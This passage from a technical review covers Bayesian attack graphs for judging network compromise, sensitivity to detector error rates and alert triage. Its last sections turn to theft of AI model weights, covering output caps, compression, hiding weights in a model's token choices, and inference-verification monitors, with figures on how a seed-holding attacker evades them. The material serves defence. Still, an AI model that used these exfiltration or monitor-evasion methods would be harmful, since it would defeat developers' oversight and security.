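The odds formula predicts the pattern for false alarms. In the example network, raising the cluster detector's false-alarm rate from 0 to 5% lowers W after an alert from 40% to 8.5%, and raising it further to 30% lowers W only to 1.7%. The effect also grew with the number of alerts, as expected when every detector has the same assumed rate. If that rate is half the true rate, the calculated odds of an event after three independent alerts on it are eight times too high.

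The negligible effect of the miss rate is more surprising, because one scenario has a silent detector between two alerts. This is probably because the model allows an attack to start at any machine. An attack that began nearby can then explain the later alert, so it matters little whether the silent detector missed a step.

The rankings probably stayed stable partly because every internal machine started with the same prior of 10%. As alerts become less reliable, the machines' probabilities move back towards their priors, and equal priors cannot reverse the order. In the example network, the priors differ, with C starting at 1.9% and L at 5%. After a cluster alert, C is at 40.3% and L at 34.4%, but L ranks above C if the false-alarm rate is above 7.6%. In the paper's own tests, only changing the prior for internal machines changed the ranking.

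### Why the results do not carry over to rare events

Both studies examined attacks that were already likely. Xie and colleagues analysed probabilities such as 83%, and *Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* gives the internet a 70% prior probability of being a source of attack. The next table applies the cluster detector's alert to events with different priors, keeping the detection rate at 0.7.

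| Prior | False-alarm rate 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 97.0% | 94.2% |
| 10% | 94.0% | 79.5% | 60.9% | 43.8% |
| 1.9% (C in the example) | 73.0% | 40.3% | 21.3% | 11.9% |
| 0.1% | 12.3% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

With a prior of 70%, a twentyfold difference in the false-alarm rate changes the probability of compromise after an alert by less than six percentage points, because the defender already believed compromise was likely. The same difference changes compromise from probable to unlikely when the prior is 1.9%, as in the example.

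At a prior of 0.1%, the answers differ by a factor of about 18, close to the twentyfold difference in the rate. For a rare event, the probability after an alert is roughly the prior times the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, so an error in either rate changes the answer by nearly the same factor. A robustness test on a simulated network under heavy attack is therefore weak evidence about a weight store that an attacker reaches in one month out of 132.

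### When several rates are wrong together

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that varying all the numbers together would be better, but they found this too difficult. The quiet month in the example network shows what they could have missed. Suppose all three detectors are silent and the true detection rates are half the assumed ones.

| Detection rates that are half the assumed value | W after three silences |
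|---|---|
| None | 0.036% |
| Laptop only | 0.068% |
| Cluster only | 0.078% |
| Storage only | 0.063% |
| All three | 0.26% |

Each error alone roughly doubles W, but together they multiply it by seven. Such errors could easily coincide, because a team that stages unrealistically easy attacks will overestimate how well all its detectors work.

Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, extended their method to changes in several numbers at once. For sensors attached to different events, the limits on the changes in log-odds add, so the limits on the factors by which the odds change multiply. Three errors that could each double the odds could together raise them up to eightfold.

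They also found that changing several probabilities together can produce a result that changing any one of them cannot. In a version of the fire-alarm example with smoke and people leaving, the probability of tampering is 2.87%. No change to a single entry in the alarm's table can lower this to 1%, but changing several entries can. An analyst who varied one entry at a time would wrongly conclude that the table was irrelevant.

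Another example is a blood test for pregnancy with a false-positive rate of 10% and a miss rate of 30%. A positive blood test combined with a negative urine test gives a 90% probability of pregnancy. To raise this to 95%, a laboratory could cut the blood test's false-positive rate to 5%, or cut it to 5.8% and the miss rate to 19.1%.

One of the paper's formulas measures a change to a single sensor's table by the larger of the log-odds changes in its two rates. This measure is too small when both changes strengthen the same report. In the blood-test example, the odds of each rate change by a factor of about 1.8, but the odds of pregnancy rise from 9 to 19, a factor of about 2.1. A defender who changes both rates of one detector should recalculate the likelihood ratio instead of relying on the formula.

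A different approach is to vary all the uncertain numbers at once, each within a plausible range. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, calculate each number's share of the resulting variance in the answer, called its Sobol index. One version of the index measures only the number's separate effect, and another also includes its interactions with the other numbers.

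One sensitivity analysis examined a probabilistic network built from a COVID-19 survey, with 55 uncertain probabilities. The probability with the second-largest effect when varied alone accounted for only about 0.01% of the variance. Another had almost 14 times as much effect when its interactions with the others were included. A team that varies the probabilities one at a time can therefore choose the wrong ones to measure.

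A defender would have to adapt these settings, which give every uncertain probability the same variance of 0.02. A false-alarm rate with a mean of 2% can't have that variance, because its largest possible variance is 0.0196. It is better to base each distribution on the detector's test record. For the record of 20 staged attacks and 100 quiet months used above, uncertainty about the false-alarm rate accounts for about 99% of the variance in the log-odds after an alert, if the prior is fixed. In that case, testing over more quiet periods would improve the estimate far more than staging more attacks.

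### Larger graphs

Recalculating the probabilities for each assumed error rate can be slow on a large graph. In *Stochastic Simulation Techniques for Inference and Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2021), Matthews, Soudjani and van Moorsel estimate them from random samples instead. A simple method generates thousands of simulated attacks and discards those that contradict the evidence. For the cluster alert, it would discard about 97% of the samples, because the detector alerts in only 3.3% of months.

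They recommend likelihood weighting, which keeps every sample and weights it by the probability of the evidence. In the example network, a sampled month gets a weight of 0.7 if C is true and 0.02 if C is false. The error rates affect only the weights, so the defender can draw the samples once and reweight them for each pair of rates with little extra computation.

Matthews and colleagues also propose a quick way to rank the starting conditions of an attack, such as whether a flaw can be exploited. They run the simulation once with the condition true and once with it false, and take the difference in the probability that the attacker reaches the target. In a small company network, the difference was 0.778 for a flaw in the database server and 0.008 for a permitted connection from the workstations to the web server.

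Two runs are enough because, before any alerts, the probability of reaching the target is a straight-line function of the probability of each condition. The same shortcut would be badly wrong for a false-alarm rate after an alert. W is 40% at a rate of 0 and 0.5% at a rate of 100%, and a straight line between them would give 39.2% at a rate of 2%. The correct value is 16.1%, from the curve

W = 0.0053 / (0.0133 + 0.981 × false-alarm rate)

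When any single probability in a Bayesian network varies, the answer equals one linear function of that probability divided by another. A defender can therefore calculate the answer exactly at three values of an error rate and use them to work out the answer at every other value.

Measuring the inputs that most affect the answer can remove much of its sensitivity to assumptions. *HAVE* (2026) describes a system that checks whether flaws are exploitable on the actual machines. Before the checks, the estimated chance of an attacker reaching the target ranged from 14% to 65%, depending on how the modeller converted public severity scores into exploit probabilities. With measured data, the estimates differed by a factor of only 1.12. They were all higher than the earlier estimates, so trying different conversions had not shown the full range of the risk.

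## What tests of these models have found

Testing a Bayesian attack graph means comparing its probabilities with what an attacker did. This requires ground truth, a reliable record of which machines the attacker controlled and when. The test alerts also need realistic errors, because the probabilities are meant to account for those errors.

Test results also depend on the score used. A ranking score measures whether compromised machines get higher probabilities than clean ones. Calibration is stricter, and requires that about one in five of the cases a model gives a 20% probability turn out to be real compromises.

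In 10,000 months of the example network, the cluster detector alerts in about 329, and an attacker reaches the weights (W) in 53 of those, or 16.1%. The model with a sensor node gives the same probability for W. A model that treats the alert as proof gives 40%, which would mean 132 months instead of 53. Both models rank months with an alert above the others, so a ranking score doesn't distinguish between them.

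Mean squared error can distinguish between the estimates of 16.1% and 40%. It is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. In months with a cluster alert, the error is 0.135 for the 16.1% estimate and 0.192 for the 40% estimate.

However, mean squared error is a poor measure of accuracy for rare events. Before any alerts, a model that gave W a probability of zero would have an error less than 1% higher than a model with the correct prior of 0.76%. A logarithmic score is more suitable. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so the penalty is infinite if an event given zero probability occurs.

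### Six sequences on three machines

Xie and colleagues tested their model on a simulated version of their example attack, from web server to file server to workstation. They wrote a sequence of 23 events that mixed the attacker's steps with ordinary activity. At several points they compared the model's results with those of a "Referee" who knew the truth. Six experiments used the same events but varied which alerts reached the model and when.

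In the first experiment, the model gave these probabilities:

| Latest evidence given to the model | Machines actually compromised | Model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Alert for a failed attack on the web server | None | Web server 83.13% |
| Nothing new | Web server, later also file server | Web server 83.13% |
| Late alert for the successful attack on the web server | Web server, file server | Web server 89.92% |
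| Alert for a changed file | Web server, file server | Web server 92.73%, file server 53.04% |
| Alert for a malicious program in the shared folder | Web server, file server | Web server 97.23%, file server 68.93%, workstation 60% |
| Alert that the program is running | All three | Web server 97.23%, file server 68.93%, workstation 100% |

By the end, the model had identified all three machines. It also gave a higher probability to the attacker's real route into the file server, a flaw in the file-sharing service (68.93%), than to the alternative, a badly configured shared folder (57.53%).

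The model's early estimates are less impressive. It gave the web server an 83.13% probability of compromise when nothing had been compromised. The estimate was the same after the attacker got in, because Xie and colleagues had withheld the next alerts, so it became right without any new evidence. Similarly, the file server's probability reached 53.04% after an alert for a file that an ordinary user had changed.

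Xie and colleagues count the workstation's 60% probability of compromise as a weak false alarm because nobody had yet run the malicious program there, though somebody did two events later. A single case can't show that 60% was wrong, because about 40% of the events to which a calibrated model gives that probability don't happen.

They also credit the model with inferring that a detector on one of the machines had missed an attack, because it gave an 85.06% probability that this detector should have alerted. But the model had the same evidence at the first check, when there was no successful attack for the detector to miss, so it must have given the same figure then.

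The 85.06% also means that the detector's node was unset, since setting it to "no alert" would have made the probability of an alert zero. The model therefore treated a detector that raised no alert as if it were missing, which is a mistake if the detector was working.

In another experiment, the model received a false alert for an attack through the shared folder, followed by the file-change alert. It correctly favoured a compromise of the file server, with a probability of 74.8%, but still gave 61.19% to the shared-folder attack, which never took place. It did best in the experiment with no false or missed alerts. The experiments covered six versions of one attack, which are enough to show that the model's probabilities change sensibly with the evidence, but far too few to measure calibration.

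### Error-free alerts on up to 70 machines

Besides the sensitivity tests described earlier, *Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* reports results for a network of 11 virtual machines. The attacker moves from the internet to a public server, then to an office machine, then to a second server. With alerts for all three steps, the model gave the internet and the three victims probabilities above 75%, the paper's threshold for high risk. When the alert for the middle step was missing, the probabilities were lower but still higher than after the first alert alone.

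The paper also simulates seven-step attacks on random networks of up to 70 machines, each with 30 vulnerabilities. For each network, it compares the lowest probability given to a compromised machine with the highest given to a healthy one. A threshold of 50% separated the two groups perfectly. Building the model and calculating the probabilities took less than 90 seconds on a laptop.

The paper acknowledges that this separation assumes no false or missed alerts. With error-free alerts, an analyst could get the same answer by listing the machines that had alerts. The simulation therefore shows that the model preserves the information in accurate alerts, but it doesn't show that the model can correct for false or missed ones.

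Error-free alerts also avoid the model's main weakness, which is that it can fail to connect two alerts if the detectors missed more than two steps between them. This can happen because, to save computation, the model follows only three steps from each possible starting machine by default.

When an attacker could reach a machine by several routes, the model gives the probability of the most likely route rather than the overall probability of compromise. In the example network, an attacker who holds both the laptop and the inference server has a 44% chance of reaching the cluster account, but this method would give 30%. Such errors may not change the ranking of machines, but a defender who compares the figure with a threshold for action would underestimate the risk.

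### Tracking an attacker through constant false alarms

Kim and Dán tested their filter with much less reliable alerts. Their main simulation uses a synthetic attack graph with 12 conditions that an attacker can achieve, 13 exploits and eight types of alert. The false-alarm rates range from 0.25 to 0.4, so the defender sees an average of 2.4 false alerts per step.

Alerts this noisy are weak evidence. One type has a false-alarm rate of 0.25, and a particular exploit triggers it with probability 0.8. It therefore appears in 1 − 0.75 × 0.2 = 85% of the steps in which the attacker tries that exploit. Its likelihood ratio is 0.85 / 0.25 = 3.4, compared with 35 for the cluster detector.

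Kim and Dán averaged the results of 100 runs of 50 steps each. At the start of each run, the defender believes the network is clean and that there is a 50% chance of facing an attacker. Theirs is the only one of the three studies to score the probabilities themselves, using the mean squared error across the 12 conditions.

The error rose sharply in the first few steps whatever the defender did, because few alerts had come in and several exploits could set off the same ones. If nobody investigated the alerts, the error kept rising until the end of the run. With the investigation rules described below, it levelled off or fell slightly.

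So the filter gradually lost track of the attacker when it had only raw alerts, even though it used the same probabilities as the simulation. A real defender would have to estimate those probabilities, and Kim and Dán leave the effect of estimation errors to future work.

### Choosing which alerts to check

An analyst can spend from a few minutes to half an hour on one alert, so a team has to choose which alerts to check. Kim and Dán propose two rules for choosing, and in their main tests the defender checks one alert per step.

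The entropy rule looks for the check that would reduce the defender's uncertainty most. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible states:

entropy = −(sum of p × log p over all states and attacker types)

The uncertainty measure is zero when the defender is certain of one state and highest when all states are equally likely. For each alert, the program works out the possible verdicts, how likely each one is and how each would change the probabilities of the states.

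The Bayes-factor rule needs less computation. For each alert, it calculates

K = probability of a genuine alert, given the other alerts / false-alarm rate

An alert is probably genuine if K is high and probably false if K is low. The defender checks the most ambiguous alert, the one with K closest to 1.

In the example network, a laptop alert on its own has a K of 0.79, so it is a good candidate for checking. If the cluster detector alerts too, the laptop alert's K rises to 5.4. The cluster alert makes a compromised laptop much more likely, so the laptop alert is less doubtful.

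Kim and Dán compared their rules with three alternatives. One always checks the alert with the lowest false-alarm rate, another picks at random, and the third is a policy trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning). In the table, 0% means no better than checking nothing, and 100% means as good as checking every alert.

| Rule for choosing an alert | Error reduction, perfect analysts | Error reduction, analysts wrong 5% of the time |
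|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 93.1% | 80.4% |
| Trained policy | 92.4% | 66.5% |
| Bayes factor | 90.2% | 88.8% |
| Lowest false-alarm rate | 60.1% | 44.0% |
| Random | 58.8% | 34.5% |

When analysts made no mistakes, checking one well-chosen alert per step gave more than 90% of the benefit of checking every alert. Choosing the most reliable type of alert was hardly better than choosing at random, because that alert often concerned an exploit irrelevant to the attacker's current position.

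In each column, 100% is the improvement from checking every alert. That improvement is smaller in the right-hand column, where analysts make mistakes, so the Bayes-factor rule's small drop from 90.2% to 88.8% doesn't mean that the mistakes did little harm.

The comparison between the two proposed rules is also uncertain. Another table in the paper gives 82.8% instead of 88.8% for the Bayes-factor rule at the same 5% error rate. At a 10% error rate, the entropy rule does better, with 98.5% against 88.3% for the Bayes-factor rule. Differences of this size are probably due to chance, but the advantage of both rules over the lowest-false-alarm rule is much larger.

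That advantage also held when Kim and Dán raised every false-alarm rate by 0.2, which produced an average of four false alerts per step. With either proposed rule, checking two alerts per step was about as good as checking all of them. The lowest-false-alarm rule needed five checks to do as well with perfect analysts, and six with analysts who had a 5% error rate.

In tests of pairs of analysts whose error rates added up to the same total, the estimates were best when one analyst was as accurate as possible and the other correspondingly inaccurate. An organisation might therefore gain more from one excellent analyst and one poor one than from two average ones, provided it knows which analyst is better.

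### Limits of the investigation results

The rules work well largely because an analyst's verdict is much stronger evidence than an alert. If analysts are wrong 5% of the time, a confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, which multiplies the alert's own ratio of 3.4. The rules still did well when false-alarm rates averaged 100%, which means every alert was always on and only the verdicts carried information.

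Real analysts may be much less accurate. At the accuracy *SIR-Bench* estimates for experienced analysts, a confirmation has a likelihood ratio of only about 0.875 / 0.25 = 3.5. Choosing the right alert to check would still help, but each check would provide far less information.

The score gives every condition equal weight, so it may also mislead a defender who is mainly concerned with one valuable target. In the example network before any alerts, W accounts for only 8% of the expected squared error across the four events, so a method could estimate W badly and still score well.

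The same problem affects a shortcut that Kim and Dán propose to reduce computation. At each step, the program ignores the least likely states, as long as their combined probability stays within a chosen limit. They tried this on a second graph, based on an attack that disrupts internet routers. With a 1% limit, the shortcut cut computing time by 85% and raised the error by 3% for the Bayes-factor rule and 11% for the entropy rule.

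Even 1% is too much for the weight store, because before any alerts this shortcut would remove every state in which the attacker has reached the weights, so W would be zero. A defender could avoid this by always keeping the states that involve the most valuable assets.

### Where to put a detector

A Bayesian attack graph can also help a team decide where to install detectors. Modelo-Howard, Bagchi and Lebanon used Bayesian networks of two real distributed systems to compare different sets of detectors and places to put them. Their results led them to a greedy algorithm, which makes the choice that looks best at each step instead of trying every combination.

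Suppose the organisation in the example network has no detectors and can install one. Wherever it is installed, its monthly detection rate is 0.7 and its false-alarm rate is 0.02. The table shows how much the detector would reveal about W.

| Event monitored | W after an alert | W after silence | Reduction in mean squared error for W |
|---|---|---|---|
| V (server) | 3.9% | 0.65% | 0.5% |
| L (laptop) | 7.9% | 0.35% | 4% |
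| C (cluster) | 16.1% | 0.24% | 11% |
| W (weights) | 21.1% | 0.23% | 14% |

The detector is most informative at the weight store and almost as informative at the cluster account. It is least informative at the inference server, because attackers rarely control that server and usually fail to get from there to the cluster.

The best detector position for estimating W may not be the best for protecting the weights, because a storage alert may arrive after the attacker has copied them, while a laptop alert leaves time to block the next step. A greedy algorithm will choose positions poorly if it measures the wrong benefit. It will also overvalue a second detector beside an existing one if it assumes that their errors are independent.

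### Scoring the defender's decisions

Other tests measure whether the probabilities lead to good decisions. CAGE-2 is a public benchmark in which a program defends a simulated network of 11 machines. The attacker tries to reach a server and interrupt its services. The defender can examine a machine, set up a decoy, remove malware or restore the machine to a safe state. It loses points for compromised machines, interrupted services and disruptive actions.

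*Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (Le and Stadler, 2025) presents a defender based on a filter like those described earlier. The network has about 10³⁹ possible states, so the defender uses a particle filter, which keeps a sample of them and updates it after each observation. The defender then learns which action to take through reinforcement learning.

Their defender outperformed CARDIFF, the top method on the benchmark's leaderboard, and needed less training. The result is encouraging for using probabilities in live defence, but it does not show that the probabilities were well calibrated, because a poor estimate does not lower the defender's score if it leads to the right action.

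The alerts are also easier to interpret than real ones. In Le and Stadler's model of CAGE-2, the detector can miss an exploit but never raises a false alarm, and examining a machine always reveals whether the attacker controls it.

*ADAPTD*, by Kim and colleagues, tests more realistic errors, with false-alarm rates of 0.1 to 0.6 per step. The defender protects a simulated network divided into five parts, and can block traffic leaving a part or evict the attacker by reinstalling every computer. The tests compare local filters, which share only a little information with their neighbours, against a central filter that collects every alert.

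When there was no attack, the central filter led to a needless eviction in 22% of 200 runs and the local filters in 5.5%. The local filters consider fewer possible attacks, which gives noisy alerts fewer chances to trigger an eviction. Kim and colleagues also tried a neural network, trained on normal activity, as the trigger for considering eviction. With the local filters, this led to needless evictions in 9% of runs, but the difference (18 runs instead of 11) could be due to chance.

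Even 5.5% would be too high for most organisations. Each run represents about three and a half days, so at that rate a company that was never attacked would reinstall all its computers about six times a year.

The benefit of combining the two defences is less certain. When there was an attack, adding blocking to eviction reduced the average cost from 596 to 546 simulation units with the local filters. The margins of error were about 35 and 29, so the ranges overlap. With the central filter, the cost fell only from 535 to 523.

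These attacks also had a 10% chance of starting at each five-minute step, and so an 88% chance of starting within 100 minutes. Real break-ins are much rarer, so a defender would need to recalculate when eviction is worthwhile. Kim and colleagues leave testing on real systems to future work.

### How much evidence comes from live networks

Very little of the evidence comes from networks in ordinary use. Of the 73 papers that Agiollo and colleagues surveyed, about a third use DARPA2000, a dataset from 2000 that contains only one kind of attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic. It also doesn't describe the network's layout, which is needed to build an attack graph. Most of the other papers use simulated or custom data.

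The survey has no separate category for live networks. Its "custom" category includes both the campus alerts that Tabia and Leray used and the simulated ten-node network of Kazeminajafabadi and colleagues, so readers cannot count the live tests from the survey. Even the campus study used severe alerts as its outcome, so it did not establish which attacks had succeeded.

The networks in these studies also tend to be small. Agiollo and colleagues found that only three of the 19 papers that build an attack graph into the detector explicitly support graphs of more than 100 nodes. They call for datasets that combine network traffic with an inventory of vulnerabilities, and for a standard benchmark for comparing methods fairly.

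Their own demonstration uses three days of recorded traffic from a test network with 25 simulated users. For each packet, they gave a detector one extra input, whether the attack graph contained a route between the two machines involved. This improved accuracy by a little over 1%. But they built the graph from detection rules for the same attacks that appeared in the test, so the gain could be smaller for an unfamiliar attack. The demonstration classifies traffic as harmless or malicious and does not test probabilities of compromise.

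None of the tests described here compared a Bayesian attack graph's probabilities with confirmed break-ins on a live network. The cluster detector in the example alerts in 3.3% of months, so one organisation would need about 250 years to collect 100 alerts for such a test. Fifty similar organisations could do the test in about five years if they pooled their records and investigated every alert thoroughly.

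With 100 such alerts, an estimate of 16.1% for W predicts about 16 real cases, give or take seven. That many alerts would be enough to reject a model with an estimate of 40%, but not one with an estimate of 12%. Checking the estimate of 0.036% after three silences would take far longer, because only one such month in about 2,760 would involve an attacker who had reached the weights, and the organisation would have to discover that attacker without its detectors.

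## Estimating whether stored model weights have been reached

Unlike the weight store in the example network, which has one way in and one detector, a real developer's store has many ways in and could have several kinds of detector. Hardly anyone has published how often these detectors miss intruders or raise false alarms, so an estimate for a real store combines a few measured rates with a lot of judgement.

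### Routes to the weights

RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and listed 38 attack routes in nine categories. Stolen passwords and software flaws fit the example graph, where the attacker reaches the weights through the cluster account. Attacks that use bribed employees, compromised suppliers, physical break-ins or forgotten copies on less secure machines may bypass that account.

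Each bypass needs its own arrow into W, the event that an attacker has reached the weights. Suppose the bypasses together have a 0.1% chance of succeeding in a month, an invented figure, and only the storage detector could notice them. After a month in which all three detectors stay silent, the probability of W is 0.077%, compared with 0.036% if there were no bypasses. The bypasses roughly double the remaining risk because silence from the laptop and cluster detectors doesn't make a bypass any less likely.

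Insiders are even harder to represent. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. If an employee whose job includes reading the weights decides to steal them, W becomes true without any break-in, and the copying is the first event that could trigger a detector.

Some routes bypass the store, such as distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies say that six China-based companies did this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. RAND counts distillation among its 38 routes, but it belongs on a separate node from W because no detector on the store could reveal it.

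### What each detector can see

RAND arranges its recommended defences in five levels, from stopping amateurs to stopping the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The first level includes access logs. The third, meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, includes automated anomaly detection and honeypots, which are decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The fourth includes hardware limits on outgoing data.

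| Detector | What it can reveal | Likely causes of false alarms | Published error rates for weight stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access log with anomaly rules | Access | New training runs, new servers | None known |
| Monitor of outgoing traffic | Copying | Surges in demand, backups | None known |
| Check for data hidden in the model's answers | Copying | Rounding differences, software changes | Some, from tests on open models |
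| Decoy credentials | Attempts to get further in | Security scans, curious staff | None known |
| Hardware attestation | Altered software | Updates, configuration mistakes | None known |

The access log has the worst false-alarm problem because starting a new inference server means reading all the weights, just as a thief would. A better rule is to look for copies that nobody approved. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy. Legitimate copies without approval should then be rare, so an unapproved copy would be strong evidence that an intruder had reached the weights. The rule would still miss a thief who siphons data from an approved copy.

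A decoy credential should have a very low false-alarm rate, but its detection rate depends on whether the intruder needs to look for credentials. Someone who already has a working password for the weight store has no reason to touch the decoy, so the lack of an alert is weak evidence against theft by an insider.

In hardware attestation, a chip signs a record of the software it has started, and another machine compares the record with an approved version. A mismatch should be entered as evidence on a node for tampering rather than on W. RAND describes a similar check that compares software with a protected reference copy, and says a mismatch may result from a breach or a simple mistake. A match doesn't rule out theft, because a thief with a stolen password can use the approved software.

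Developers' documents describe defences rather than error rates. In May 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. They include preliminary limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. In an accompanying report, Anthropic said its first implementation would almost certainly be imperfect. An outside analyst could use such a list to draw the sensor nodes but would have to guess the probabilities in their tables.

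### How a cap on outgoing data buys time

Model weights are unusually large compared with other data worth stealing. If the developer limits how fast data can leave the store, copying the weights takes a thief longer, and the detectors have more chances to detect the theft.

RAND suggests allowing each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month and capping the number of accounts at, for example, 50. It notes that some leading models are already 1 TB or larger, but advises assuming an effective size at least ten times smaller, since a thief could copy a less precise version.

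Compression could shrink the weights further. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) accept a compressed copy that is impractical to run, because a thief can retrain it afterwards. They report that a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 1.6 percentage points lower on a general-knowledge test after 16-fold compression. A model with 7 billion parameters lost nine points at about sevenfold compression, though they retrained it on only a twentieth as much text.

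With 1 TB of weights and RAND's quota, the time needed is the size of the copy divided by the monthly output:

| Data to copy | One account | 50 accounts | Daily detection rate needed to catch the 50-account theft 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB, uncompressed | 83 years | 20 months | 0.5% |
| 100 GB, RAND's tenfold reduction | 8.3 years | 2 months | 4.8% |
| 62.5 GB, 16-fold compression | 5.2 years | 38 days | 7.6% |

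The table assumes that the thief uses the quotas evenly through each month. The last column also assumes that each day gives an independent chance of detection, which overstates the protection if the same thief can evade the detector every day.

The quota is much less protective than it looks because 50 accounts could together send out 600 GB a year, or 60% of the uncompressed weights. RAND elsewhere gives 1% a year as an example of a suitable limit on total output. To use the whole allowance, a thief would have to control all 50 accounts and risk being caught each time they took one over. With five accounts, copying 100 GB would take 20 months.

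Another of RAND's examples is much stricter, limiting a server to 400 KB an hour. At that rate, the server would release about 3.5 GB a year, so copying 100 GB would take more than 28 years. The limit is equivalent to about 100 bytes a second, although RAND gives it as about 100 bits a second.

More time helps only if the detector has a reasonable chance of working. Brown and colleagues calculate a thief's chance of escaping detection as

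P(escape) = (1 − p)ᵀ

where p is the daily detection rate and T is the number of days. They assume a p of 0.1%, on the grounds that attackers would adjust their activity to keep it low. At that rate, a thief who needs two months escapes 94% of the time. The 0.1% is not a measurement, and a developer that wants to rely on its cap should stage slow thefts to find its own figure.

The size of model weights helps protect them, but the techniques used to build models lack this advantage. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these techniques, which exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak in a conversation. A cap on outgoing data would hardly slow such a leak, and a low probability for W is weak evidence about whether one has happened.

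### Copying hidden in the model's answers

A cap on researchers' output does not cover the model's answers to customers. An attacker who controls an inference server could hide the weights in those answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Several tokens are often plausible, so the attacker can encode the weights in the choice between them.

Brown and colleagues estimate how fast an attacker could copy the weights of a 1.8-trillion-parameter model through customer accounts. They assume the attacker controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the data sent to them. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, copying the uncompressed weights would take 16 years. With 32-fold compression, which they call extreme, it would take about six months. If each account also receives one image a day, copying the compressed weights would take less than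 four days.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose rerunning a random sample of requests on a trusted server. The random numbers used to choose tokens come from a recorded seed, so the trusted server should choose nearly the same tokens. Small rounding differences between machines can change the choice when two tokens are almost tied, which causes false alarms.

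An attacker who wants to avoid detection must hide the data among such near-ties. For one model, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that this leaves the attacker less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity, so copying 1 TB would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The two papers' results have opposite effects on the copying time, however. If the weights could be compressed 16-fold, the 200 days would fall to about 12.

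The false-alarm rate is uncertain because the paper gives it as below 1% per token in one place and as 0.01% per token in another. If false alarms were independent, a 500-token answer would contain at least one 99% of the time at a rate of 1% and 5% of the time at a rate of 0.01%.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) gives a false-alarm rate that is much easier to use. The monitor first measures how often harmless answers contain mismatches that near-ties are unlikely to explain. It then keeps a running score, which grows if answers with such mismatches become more frequent, and raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

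That guarantee holds only while the model, its software and the mix of customer requests stay the same as during calibration. A software update could therefore cause a false alarm or require recalibration.

The detection rate depends heavily on the attacker. The next table shows how often the monitor raised an alarm within 250 answers. An attacker who knows the seed can tell which tokens are nearly tied and hide more data by using looser ties.

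| Model | Attacker without the seed | With the seed, fastest setting tested | With the seed, slowest setting tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 100% | 5.6% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 100% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The monitor raised no false alarms in 1,000 simulated streams per model. The streams reuse a smaller set of recorded answers, so they are weaker evidence than 1,000 separate tests. Raising an alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' scheme classes as dangerous produced a false alarm in nearly every harmless stream.

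A Bayesian attack graph that includes this monitor needs a node for the attacker's type, like the one for skilled attackers who evade every detector. If the attacker doesn't have the seed, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of at least 1 / 0.01 = 100, and the absence of an alarm almost rules out copying by this route. If a careful attacker has the seed, the absence of an alarm provides almost no evidence against copying.

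The test was also very short compared with a real theft. At the fastest setting for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 250 answers of typical length would carry about 270 bytes. Copying a terabyte would need vastly more answers and give the monitor many more chances to detect the theft. The monitor could still miss the theft if the attacker's mismatches stay within the range it accepts as harmless. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such slow leaks may be tolerable for bulk weights but could expose small secrets.

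### Combining many weak alerts

Research on stealing ordinary data shows how much a defender can learn from poor detectors. *Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention* (Mc Carthy, Sinha and colleagues, 2016) studies theft through the Domain Name System, which computers use to look up internet addresses. Malicious software cuts a file into pieces and sends each piece as part of a lookup for a domain that the attacker owns. Firewalls normally let lookups through, so a cap on a weight store's outgoing data has to count them too.

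The detector measures how much information the lookups carry. At its stricter setting, it flagged 35% of malicious connections and 20% of harmless ones, so an alert had a likelihood ratio of 1.75. At the more sensitive setting, it flagged 45% and 30%, for a ratio of 1.5.

The defender gets useful evidence by watching many connections to the same domain. Suppose 64 computers contact it and the detector uses the stricter setting. A malicious domain should produce about 22 alerts and a harmless one about 13. If the detector's errors are independent, 22 alerts multiply the odds that the domain is malicious by 36, while 13 alerts divide them by 27.

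Mc Carthy and colleagues built a filter that combines the alerts and decides which connections to monitor next. On a test network of ten virtual machines, it classified all the attack traffic and 99.5% of the ordinary traffic correctly. They attribute the errors to traffic that didn't always follow the measured rates.

They also ran simulations in which the detector's true error rates differed from the assumed ones. The filter still identified every malicious domain in all but two of the combinations they tried. Performance suffered when false alarms were very common or when both assumed rates were far from the true ones. This is encouraging, but they scored only the final verdicts, not the probabilities.

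A weight store offers fewer chances to average out errors, because a thief may use one server and one connection. The attacker in these tests also used a freely available tool and did not adapt to the defence. A patient thief could keep each day's traffic close to normal, which would lower the likelihood ratio of an alert towards 1.

### Choosing a prior for a rare theft

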